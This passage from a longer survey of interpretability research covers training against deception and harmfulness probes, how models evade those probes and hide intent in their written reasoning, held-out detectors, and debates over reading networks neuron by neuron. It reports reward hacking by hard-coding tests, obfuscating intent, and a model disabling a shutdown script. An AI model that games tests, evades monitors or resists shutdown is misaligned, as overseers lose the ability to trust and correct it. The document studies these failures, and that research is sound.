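Taufeeque and colleagues studied cheating that earns reward even when no labeller makes a mistake. Their models had to write a Python function and could see the test case used to grade it. Because of a penalty on length, hard-coding the expected answer earned more reward than solving the problem. The researchers added a second penalty, based on a deception probe, and varied its strength.

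Some models became honest. Others kept cheating but wrote text that the probe scored as honest, for instance by presenting the hard-coded answer as a sensible engineering decision. A person reading the responses could have spotted much of this. Stronger probe and KL penalties made training substantially more likely to produce an honest model for all four models tested. With strong enough penalties, the models passed as many tests as models that had never had an incentive to cheat, so honesty did not measurably reduce their ability.

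More surprisingly, general deception probes stopped working on models trained without any probe penalty. As these models learned to hard-code, the probes' AUC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, and the share of responses that endorsed hard-coding as acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. The models had apparently stopped representing hard-coding as deceptive. If so, the probes could still detect what the models represented as deceptive, but that no longer included hard-coding. A new probe trained on examples of hard-coding had an AUC of 1.00. Adding a probe penalty to the reward did not make the change larger.

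This weakens the case for a complete ban. If a developer follows Mowshowitz's rule and keeps every probe out of training, the probes may still stop working, because ordinary reinforcement learning can change what the model treats as deceptive. The developer has to check the probes again after training, whether or not they were used in it.

### Training directly against a probe

The studies by Cundy and Gleave and by Taufeeque's group both kept the gradient away from the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers in Zurich and Tübingen did the opposite and used the probe as the only signal for alignment. They removed the refusal behaviour from Llama 3 8B, and also used Mistral 7B, which never had any. They then tried to make both models harmless:

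1. They trained a probe to separate 750 harmful responses from 750 harmless ones.
2. The model wrote responses to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scored every token.
3. They updated a small add-on to the model's weights to lower the loss.
4. They either left the probe as it was (*frozen*) or ran the 1,500 labelled responses through the changed model and continued fitting the probe to the new activations (*continuously updated*).

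They repeated the last three steps 50 times. If z is the probe's score for a token, with positive scores meaning harmful, the loss is

loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

A token that scores 1.5 adds 2.5 to the sum, one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing, so the activations only have to be on the harmless side of the boundary, with some margin. The KL term compares the model with its starting point on ordinary harmless instructions, which protects general abilities but doesn't restrict how the model's responses to harmful prompts can change. Another version used 16 nonlinear probes and counted a token as harmful if any of them flagged it.

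With frozen probes, the probe part of the loss fell to zero, but the models stayed harmful. Every model stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how useful a response is to someone who wants to do harm. The activations for harmful and harmless responses had both moved in the same direction until all of them lay on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The two groups were still as separate as before, but the boundary no longer lay between them.

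Harmfulness fell substantially when the researchers continuously updated the probes. They picked the least harmful version of each model that kept at least 95% of its score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. On Mistral, the method balanced safety and ability better than DPO with the same data, until both had 5,000 pairs of examples.

To make Qwen3-14B more honest, the researchers trained it for 30 steps using examples of models that had been told to lie. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked plainly. In one prompt, the user demands an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo, while the trained model explained that the animal was real.

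The share of honest responses rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a group of nonlinear probes, and 0.75 with a group of linear probes. The ranking of the three is uncertain with only 100 prompts, but the rise to 0.75 is far larger than chance would explain. The result is also hard to attribute to gaming, because the model had to apply what it learned from instructed lies to a different kind of lie.

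Refitting the probe was decisive here, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that it made little difference to honesty in their experiments. The difference probably depends on whether training can push directly on the activations through the gradient. When it can, a fixed boundary is easy to cross, so the probe has to be refitted as the activations change. When the probe's score is only part of a reward, training does not push the activations across the boundary, so there is little need to refit.

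### When a bomb becomes a recipe

The harmless models seldom refused harmful requests, with explicit refusals making up at most 1% of the responses to harmful prompts in the selected models. Many responses reinterpreted the request instead. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that in cooking a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish, and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, such as a program missing its important lines. A large share of responses, especially from Mistral, was broken or repetitive text.

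This happens because the loss penalises activations that look harmful but contains no example of a good response. A refusal, a recipe and gibberish all satisfy it equally well. These models did not already tend to refuse, so training made them harmless in other ways.

The method succeeded in making responses less dangerous, and, unexpectedly, removing the direction that controls refusals did little to undo this. That removal raised ordinary Llama's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the probe-trained models' scores by at most 0.07, presumably because they hardly relied on refusing. But the resulting behaviour is not what a developer would want. A user with a legitimate question about explosives would rather be told that the model won't help than receive a recipe. Presenting a program as working when it doesn't is also a small deception, so training against one unwanted trait may have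 encouraged another.

The honesty experiment had no such side effect, and its responses stayed coherent and relevant. Qwen already knew how to challenge a false claim, so it had an easy and good way to satisfy the probe. This fits Nanda's suggestion that training takes the path of least resistance, so an intervention doesn't need to be unbreakable if behaving well is easier for the model than breaking it. A developer could probably avoid the earlier side effect by teaching the model to refuse first, or by combining the probe with examples of good refusals.

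### Did fresh probes still work?

To find out whether the training had ruined the models for testing, the researchers trained new linear probes on the finished models. The table shows the AUC, which measures how well these probes separated labelled examples they had not been trained on.

| Probe used in training | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
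| One linear probe, frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 | – |
| 16 nonlinear probes, updated | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The new probes worked almost as well as on the original models, even where the old probe had failed completely. In this experiment, training ruined a particular probe but left the information it had relied on in place. This answers one of Nanda's questions, whether someone who trains against a frozen probe can fit another one afterwards.

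Nanda was more worried about probes that developers refit during training. On this view, a frozen probe only teaches the model to avoid one direction, while constant refitting pushes the model to become impossible to probe and will eventually succeed. The results give little sign of this, but the harmlessness runs lasted only 50 steps and used about 800 responses, while a frontier run may use many millions. When the researchers discarded the probe and trained a new one after every step, some of the later layers became harder to read, which is weak evidence for Nanda's view.

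The labelled responses behind the table come from existing datasets, so a high AUC shows that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text when it reads it. It doesn't show whether the probe would catch the trained model's own remaining misbehaviour, which is what a tester needs to know. That misbehaviour may be exactly the part that got past the earlier probes. On MASK, where the researchers measured honesty, a new probe had an AUC of 0.69–0.72 after training, compared with 0.73 before. Training barely changed how well probes detected that kind of lie, but they were never very good at it.

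Probe readings can be hard to interpret. A new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in the trained model's dessert recipe. The researchers take this to mean that the harmful concept is still detectable. It could equally mean that the probe responds to the word itself, whether or not the model is representing anything harmful.

None of this shows that a probe would survive a determined adversary, since researchers who set out to defeat activation monitors have often succeeded.

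### Penalties on written reasoning

The largest-scale evidence of obfuscation comes from models' written reasoning, not their activations. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and led it to hide its intent. OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of frontier models.

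Without such a penalty, the models often wrote their plans openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and another language model that read their reasoning could flag the misbehaviour. Penalising these thoughts is tempting because it may improve performance in the short run. For developers who want to show users only reasoning that complies with their policies, OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean it up, so that the original can still be used for monitoring.

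This supports Mowshowitz's objection more directly than any of the probe experiments do, because it comes from a frontier developer's work on its own reasoning models.

If a probe stops working, a developer can often train another on the same activations. But no one can recover a model's plans from its written reasoning once it stops writing them down. Written reasoning is also more valuable to protect because people can read it without special tools.

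### Keeping a test independent

A *held-out detector* is one that a developer uses for testing but not for training. Cundy and Gleave recommend having one whenever a lie detector influences the training labels. Making it independent enough of the detector used in training is hard. Two linear probes trained on the same examples tend to miss the same lies, even if they read different layers. A probe built from different data is better, and a different kind of evidence, such as a check of what the model's code does, is better still.

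Even a detector that nobody has trained against can go out of date, as the general deception probes did in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments. The developer therefore has to refit it to the finished model, using labelled examples of the behaviour. These are easy to get for hard-coded answers, which a program can recognise, but there are none for a kind of deception that nobody has noticed.

Developers can also make a held-out detector less useful without using gradients from it, by retraining until a model passes. Suppose a model that has learned to evade the training probe has a 10% chance of also passing the held-out test. A developer who makes small changes and retrains after each failure, then stops at the first pass, has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of accepting such a model within ten attempts. The test stays useful only if the developer looks for the cause of a failure instead of just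 trying again.

The mildest way to use an internal signal is to change only the data. A developer can use a probe to remove bad examples before training, or have people read flagged transcripts and repair the tasks, as Anthropic says it has done. Training then never optimises the detector's score directly, and a few repairs put far less pressure on the detector than thousands of updates would. But this is not enough to protect the detector if reinforcement learning follows. Cundy and Gleave used their detector only to label data, and the GRPO models still learned to evade it, because they could explore a reward built from those labels. The same detector did much less harm when the model learned from fixed responses.

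Filtering also makes the detector somewhat less useful for testing. If a probe finds 900 of the 1,000 deceptive examples in a dataset, the remaining 100 are the kind it misses. A model that learns to deceive from those 100 will probably deceive in ways the probe also misses, so the filtering will appear to have worked. A developer who filters with a probe should therefore test the trained model with a different method, which could be as simple as having a language model read its responses.

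## Does practical use require understanding the whole model?

Every tool developers have used so far gives a partial view of a model, and researchers disagree about whether partial views can ever be enough. Some think only a thorough account of how the network works will reveal the most serious problems. Others would rather use whatever helps with today's problems, and sceptics doubt that thorough accounts will ever be good enough to guide engineering.

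### The case for a thorough account

Someone who trains a probe for flattery must already suspect flattery. With a thorough account of how a model works, an auditor could examine its parts and notice one that shouldn't be there, even if nobody had thought to look for it.

This would matter most for deception, because a model that is good at deceiving people will appear to behave well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that training could unintentionally give a model the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power. Nobody has solid evidence of this from real use, which Amodei attributes partly to researchers' inability to catch a model in the middle of a deceitful thought.

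Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, as Gülen (2025) reported in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, cites his longer forecast of 5–10 years until anyone reliably understands a model's internals. The goal and the forecast are compatible because detecting most problems doesn't require full understanding. Progress towards the 2027 goal is hard to measure because nobody knows how many problems a model has. In the auditing game, where the model's hidden motive is known to the researchers, auditors with a natural language autoencoder and no training data succeeded at most 15% of the time.

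Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) gives reasons to expect progress. It opens with an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off before the release, but they had no way to diagnose the problem. Goodfire thinks tools for such diagnoses are achievable because researchers can read every number in a network and repeat any experiment as often as they like, which biologists can't do with living things. Language models can take over the tedious labelling, so the work can grow with computing power. The field is also tiny, and Goodfire guessed that fewer than 150 people worked on it full-time.

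Researchers have already found some surprisingly tidy structure in models. They can read a species' place on the tree of life from a genomics model's activations, and they have found that language models represent numbers along a helix, which lets the models add by rotation. Goodfire concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour such findings can eventually explain. Its argument about access is good, but access to every number doesn't guarantee that a person can make sense of them all. The field is young, which is a reason to keep trying but little indication of whether the attempt will succeed.

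### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Neel Nanda leads, announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now begins with a long-term goal, such as catching a model that is scheming against its developer. It then picks a *proxy task*, a problem on today's models whose solution would show measurable progress towards that goal, and tries the simplest methods first. If two weeks of open-ended exploration produce nothing that helps with a task or predicts something new, the team stops by default.

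The team's experience with SAEs was one reason. It had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features, without knowing how accurate they needed to be. The team learned more from later tests on concrete tasks, where SAEs often did worse than simpler methods. It came to think that SAEs are good for discovering the unexpected, but that a purpose-made dataset is better once researchers know what they want to study.

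In another case, researchers investigated behaviour that looked like self-preservation by trying the simplest method first. Gemini was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that the machine would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to let the shutdown happen. Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems came first. When they wrote in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, and the project ended without anyone examining the model's activations. Another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the same instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

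Nanda used to hold the ambitious view. By the time of the interview, he thought its boldest version was probably unachievable, because he saw no way to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems. He described the change as going from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium one. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he objects that people demand more rigour from black-box methods than from interpretability, when neither is highly reliable. He wants several imperfect safeguards, each covering some of the others' gaps.

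The record so far favours this approach. Tracing Claude's Russian replies to faulty translations and using probes to detect misuse of Gemini are among the clearest practical successes, and neither required anyone to understand most of the model. But people had already noticed these problems or could describe them in advance, and proponents of the ambitious view expect partial tools to do well on such problems. Nanda's team doesn't rule out complete reverse-engineering and wants work on it to continue as one bet among several, though its members disagree about how large that bet should be.

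### The sceptics

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the ambitious project rests on a mistaken view of neural networks. A large model can take up a terabyte, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must omit nearly all of that. If behaviour depends on many weak interactions, the omitted part may be what matters. Weather forecasters face a similar problem and work with pressure and temperature rather than individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying networks from the top down, starting with patterns spread over many neurons.

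Their argument counts against explaining a model by building up from its smallest parts, but it doesn't rule out all white-box tools. Linear probes, persona vectors and steering are compatible with it because they can use a difference-in-means direction, which is a pattern spread over many neurons.

In 2023, Stephen Casper, whose later work on audits defends white-box access, complained that interpretability papers didn't show practical value. He found four papers with "interpretability" in their titles at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and none tied its method to a practical use. He gave the example of a neuron that seems to detect dogs. Showing that pictures of dogs activate the neuron supports this interpretation, but he argued that engineers should want to see the interpretation used, for example by removing the neuron and correctly predicting what the network can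 no longer do.

In a similar test, Casper and colleagues planted 12 *trojans* (hidden triggers that cause wrong answers) in an image classifier. People then used one of nine tools to try to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice question. Even with the better tools, they chose the right answer less than half the time on average. They did best with all nine tools combined.

Better evidence could answer this complaint. Auditing games for language models now provide the kind of tests Casper wanted, and the results vary by tool and by how hard the flaw is to find. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is harder to settle, because success on one behaviour doesn't show that the rest of the network is equally simple.

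### Do task scores crowd out understanding?

A critic objected in 2026 to judging tools by tasks. The critic argued that interpretability has two standards of success, learning how a model works and improving a chosen measurement, and that the second tends to displace the first. Studying internals takes work that black-box methods avoid. If the two approaches compete on the same measurement, the projects that survive will be those that improved it, whether or not anyone learned anything about the model.

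The critic's main example is the natural language autoencoder, which in this view could fail both as an explanation and as a practical tool. Its descriptions explain little because nobody can trace them back to the parts of the activation that produced them. They also contain invented details, which is a serious fault in a monitor.

Other researchers doubted that anyone can plan important discoveries by starting from their uses. Newton, for example, could not have said what mechanics would be used for before he developed it. Defenders of the pragmatic approach replied that most progress comes from modest steps.

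Nanda's team had anticipated part of this. They count a successful prediction as a task. A researcher who thinks that a certain mechanism causes a behaviour can predict what an intervention will do and then try it. With tasks like this, researchers need not choose between understanding and usefulness. The SAE work of 2024 also suggests that avoiding practical tasks doesn't protect understanding. Researchers were already optimising for reconstruction accuracy, which was a poor guide to whether they understood anything.

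The objection is stronger for choosing projects. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic mostly follows its curiosity about odd behaviour and uses tasks as a final check. The team ran the experiments that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which Nanda's team presents as a leading example of practical interpretability. So a project can produce a useful result even if no task guided it from the start. Nanda's team accepts this but thinks few researchers have the judgement to work that way without getting lost.

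### Are single neurons readable after all?

Much of this dispute depends on how complicated networks are, and results from 2026 suggest that they may be more orderly than researchers had thought. The results concern *neurons*, the individual numbers that the feed-forward part of each layer computes and then combines to produce its output. For years, most researchers believed that a typical neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, which SAEs are meant to separate.

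Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped establish that belief and now rejects it. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, returns to a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long taken it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata noticed that cat faces and car fronts both have a V shape. The Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) that the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

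Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length, also describes a language-model neuron that detects "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", although the last phrase doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this *recursive generalization*: a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect others, each related to the one before. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparently random characters in web addresses. These characters were encoded text, and decoding them revealed words with "pr".

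Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a *pole*. The estimates are:

| Share of neuron poles | What Cammarata found |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. The new estimate, from a random sample of 500 neurons, is that about 70% have one main meaning. Mowshowitz warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement, because the figures come from different models. The 70% figure is for the same model, but it still depends on what counts as one meaning. The sample gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so sampling error is a small concern compared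 with that definition.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. People easily find a theme in almost any collection of things, so a theme found afterwards proves little. The V-shape label is convincing because it correctly excludes the dobermann. A fair test of the 90% would check whether each label predicts its neuron's activity on new texts better than labels shuffled among neurons do. Cammarata has promised a technical paper with more detail.

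Reactions to the essay ranged from claims that it was a historic moment in science to Nanda's view that it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron's label describes only what the neuron responds to. A *circuit* is a set of parts that together produce a behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features. The test used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has".

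Let m be how much more strongly the model favours the right verb than the wrong one. The researchers replaced parts of the network with their average activations and used two measures:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every part is at its average. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model and 0 with nothing. If m is 3.8 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95, and if m is 0.2 with everything except the circuit, completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because it means that little of the behaviour comes from outside the circuit.

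About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, matching SAE features. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the output of the feed-forward layers, where the neurons have already been mixed together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap with SAE features.

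There is a mathematical reason to expect training to line concepts up with individual neurons more than with entries of the residual stream. One can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour, but the feed-forward part applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the result.

Neurons also have practical advantages for following a training run. They exist in every snapshot of the model, so researchers don't have to retrain an SAE for each one, and there is no reconstruction error. In a second task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for the step from city to state. Steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

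However, the researchers chose both behaviours beforehand, and the grammar sentences follow fixed templates. A circuit can fully explain how the model handles a template and still omit most of what it does with verbs in other sentences. The study shows that neurons are a good place to look for an answer once someone has a question about the model. Cammarata makes the larger claim that one could start without a question and read the whole model.

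### What knowing most neurons leaves out

Cammarata argues that explaining the whole network may be easier than explaining only the part that concerns safety, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. A researcher who goes straight for "deception" has to find a vague idea among thousands of unexplained neurons, and that idea may consist of smaller pieces that nobody would think to search for. The argument ends with the claim that reading the neurons might be most of what safety needs, which Cammarata calls highly speculative.

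The crossword argument is plausible, but even a few percent of a large network is a lot. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the unexplained 2–4% amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. That is enough for hundreds of mechanisms the size of the grammar circuit. A mechanism in that remainder would still have to exchange information with neurons that researchers understand, which might reveal it, but nobody has shown that it would. Wiblin raised much the same worry with Nanda, that if people understand 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%.

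Nanda's more basic reply is that neurons with harmless labels can do something harmful together. In his joking example, reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active along with a representation of socks. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs and nearly 5 quadrillion groups of three. Nobody can check them all, so understanding the combinations would require some rule for predicting which ones matter.

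The parts outside the neurons also need explaining. Attention determines which earlier tokens influence the current one, and neuron labels don't describe that. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, agrees that the feed-forward layers are already fairly tractable but expects that the residual stream and attention will each need a different tool.

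Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about length also still applies. If every pole in Qwen3-32B had a ten-word label, the labels would fill more than 300 novels. A language model could read them and answer questions about them, which makes length less of an obstacle than it was a few years ago. But an auditor would depend on that model to notice what matters, and might not know what to ask it.

The neuron findings support the pragmatic view more than the enthusiasm about solving interpretability suggests. If most neurons have a recognisable function, partial tools require fewer resources and their readings are easier to check. Dean Ball of OpenAI, in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), describes the larger benefit as something like a near-perfect brain scan of every deployed model, which would reveal deception as it happens. Ball welcomed Cammarata's essay but warns that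 Cammarata may be right about the neurons and wrong about the implications.

### Which uses need a complete account?

The ambitious argument combines finding problems that nobody anticipated with concluding that none exist, but these aims need very different amounts of knowledge. An SAE with large gaps can still reveal an unanticipated problem, because that takes only one good lead. For example, a feature for guilt drew attention to a model emptying files it could not delete. The same SAE can't establish that no such problem exists, because that requires ruling out everywhere one could be.

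| Use | Does it need a complete account? | What it needs instead, or in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of one fault | No | An experiment that confirms the suspected cause |
| Filtering training data | No | A comparison of models trained with and without the removed examples |
| Monitoring known kinds of misuse | No | Measured rates of misses and false alarms |
| Changing one trait in training | Partly | Tests for side effects on other behaviour |
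| Removing dangerous knowledge for good | Nearly | Attempts to bring the knowledge back |
| Certifying that a model has no hidden aim | Yes, or close to it | Independent evidence about what the inspection could miss |

Anthropic had certification in mind early on. Its *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) lists the difficulty of certifying that a model is truly safe among the costs of not understanding networks. How much coverage this takes depends on how sure a developer wants to be. Let p be the chance of a hidden aim before the inspection and c the chance that the inspection would find it if it existed. If the inspection raises no false alarms and finds nothing, the remaining chance is

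p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

If p is 10%, an inspection that finds nothing lowers the chance to 5.3% when c is 50%, and to 1.1% when c is 90%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 requires a c of about 99.9%. An inspection that labels 90% of the neurons one by one could have a c far below 90% if hidden aims arise from unusual combinations of neurons.

Reducing the chance from 10% to 1.1% would still be very useful, and this is Nanda's case for combining imperfect safeguards. A second inspection that catches half of the remaining cases would lower the chance to about 0.55%, but this assumes the two inspections fail independently. A behavioural test and a reading of the model's internals could both miss an aim that is inactive during testing, in which case the second inspection would add almost nothing.

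Removing knowledge needs nearly as much coverage, and Nanda used a well-known experiment to explain why to Wiblin. David Bau's group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change seemed deep, because the model gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. Later work found that mentioning the tower could make the model answer "Rome" when asked where Barack Obama was born. The edit had apparently left the old fact in place and added a much stronger one, which also overrode other facts.

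A developer who suppresses a model's knowledge of biological weapons before publishing its weights would have to know that no usable copy of that knowledge remains anywhere in the network. Anyone who has the weights can try to undo the suppression, which is much easier than teaching the model the subject again. For a demonstration, a remaining copy hardly matters. Keeping the material out of pretraining avoids the need to search the network for copies, but the filter then has to be nearly complete.
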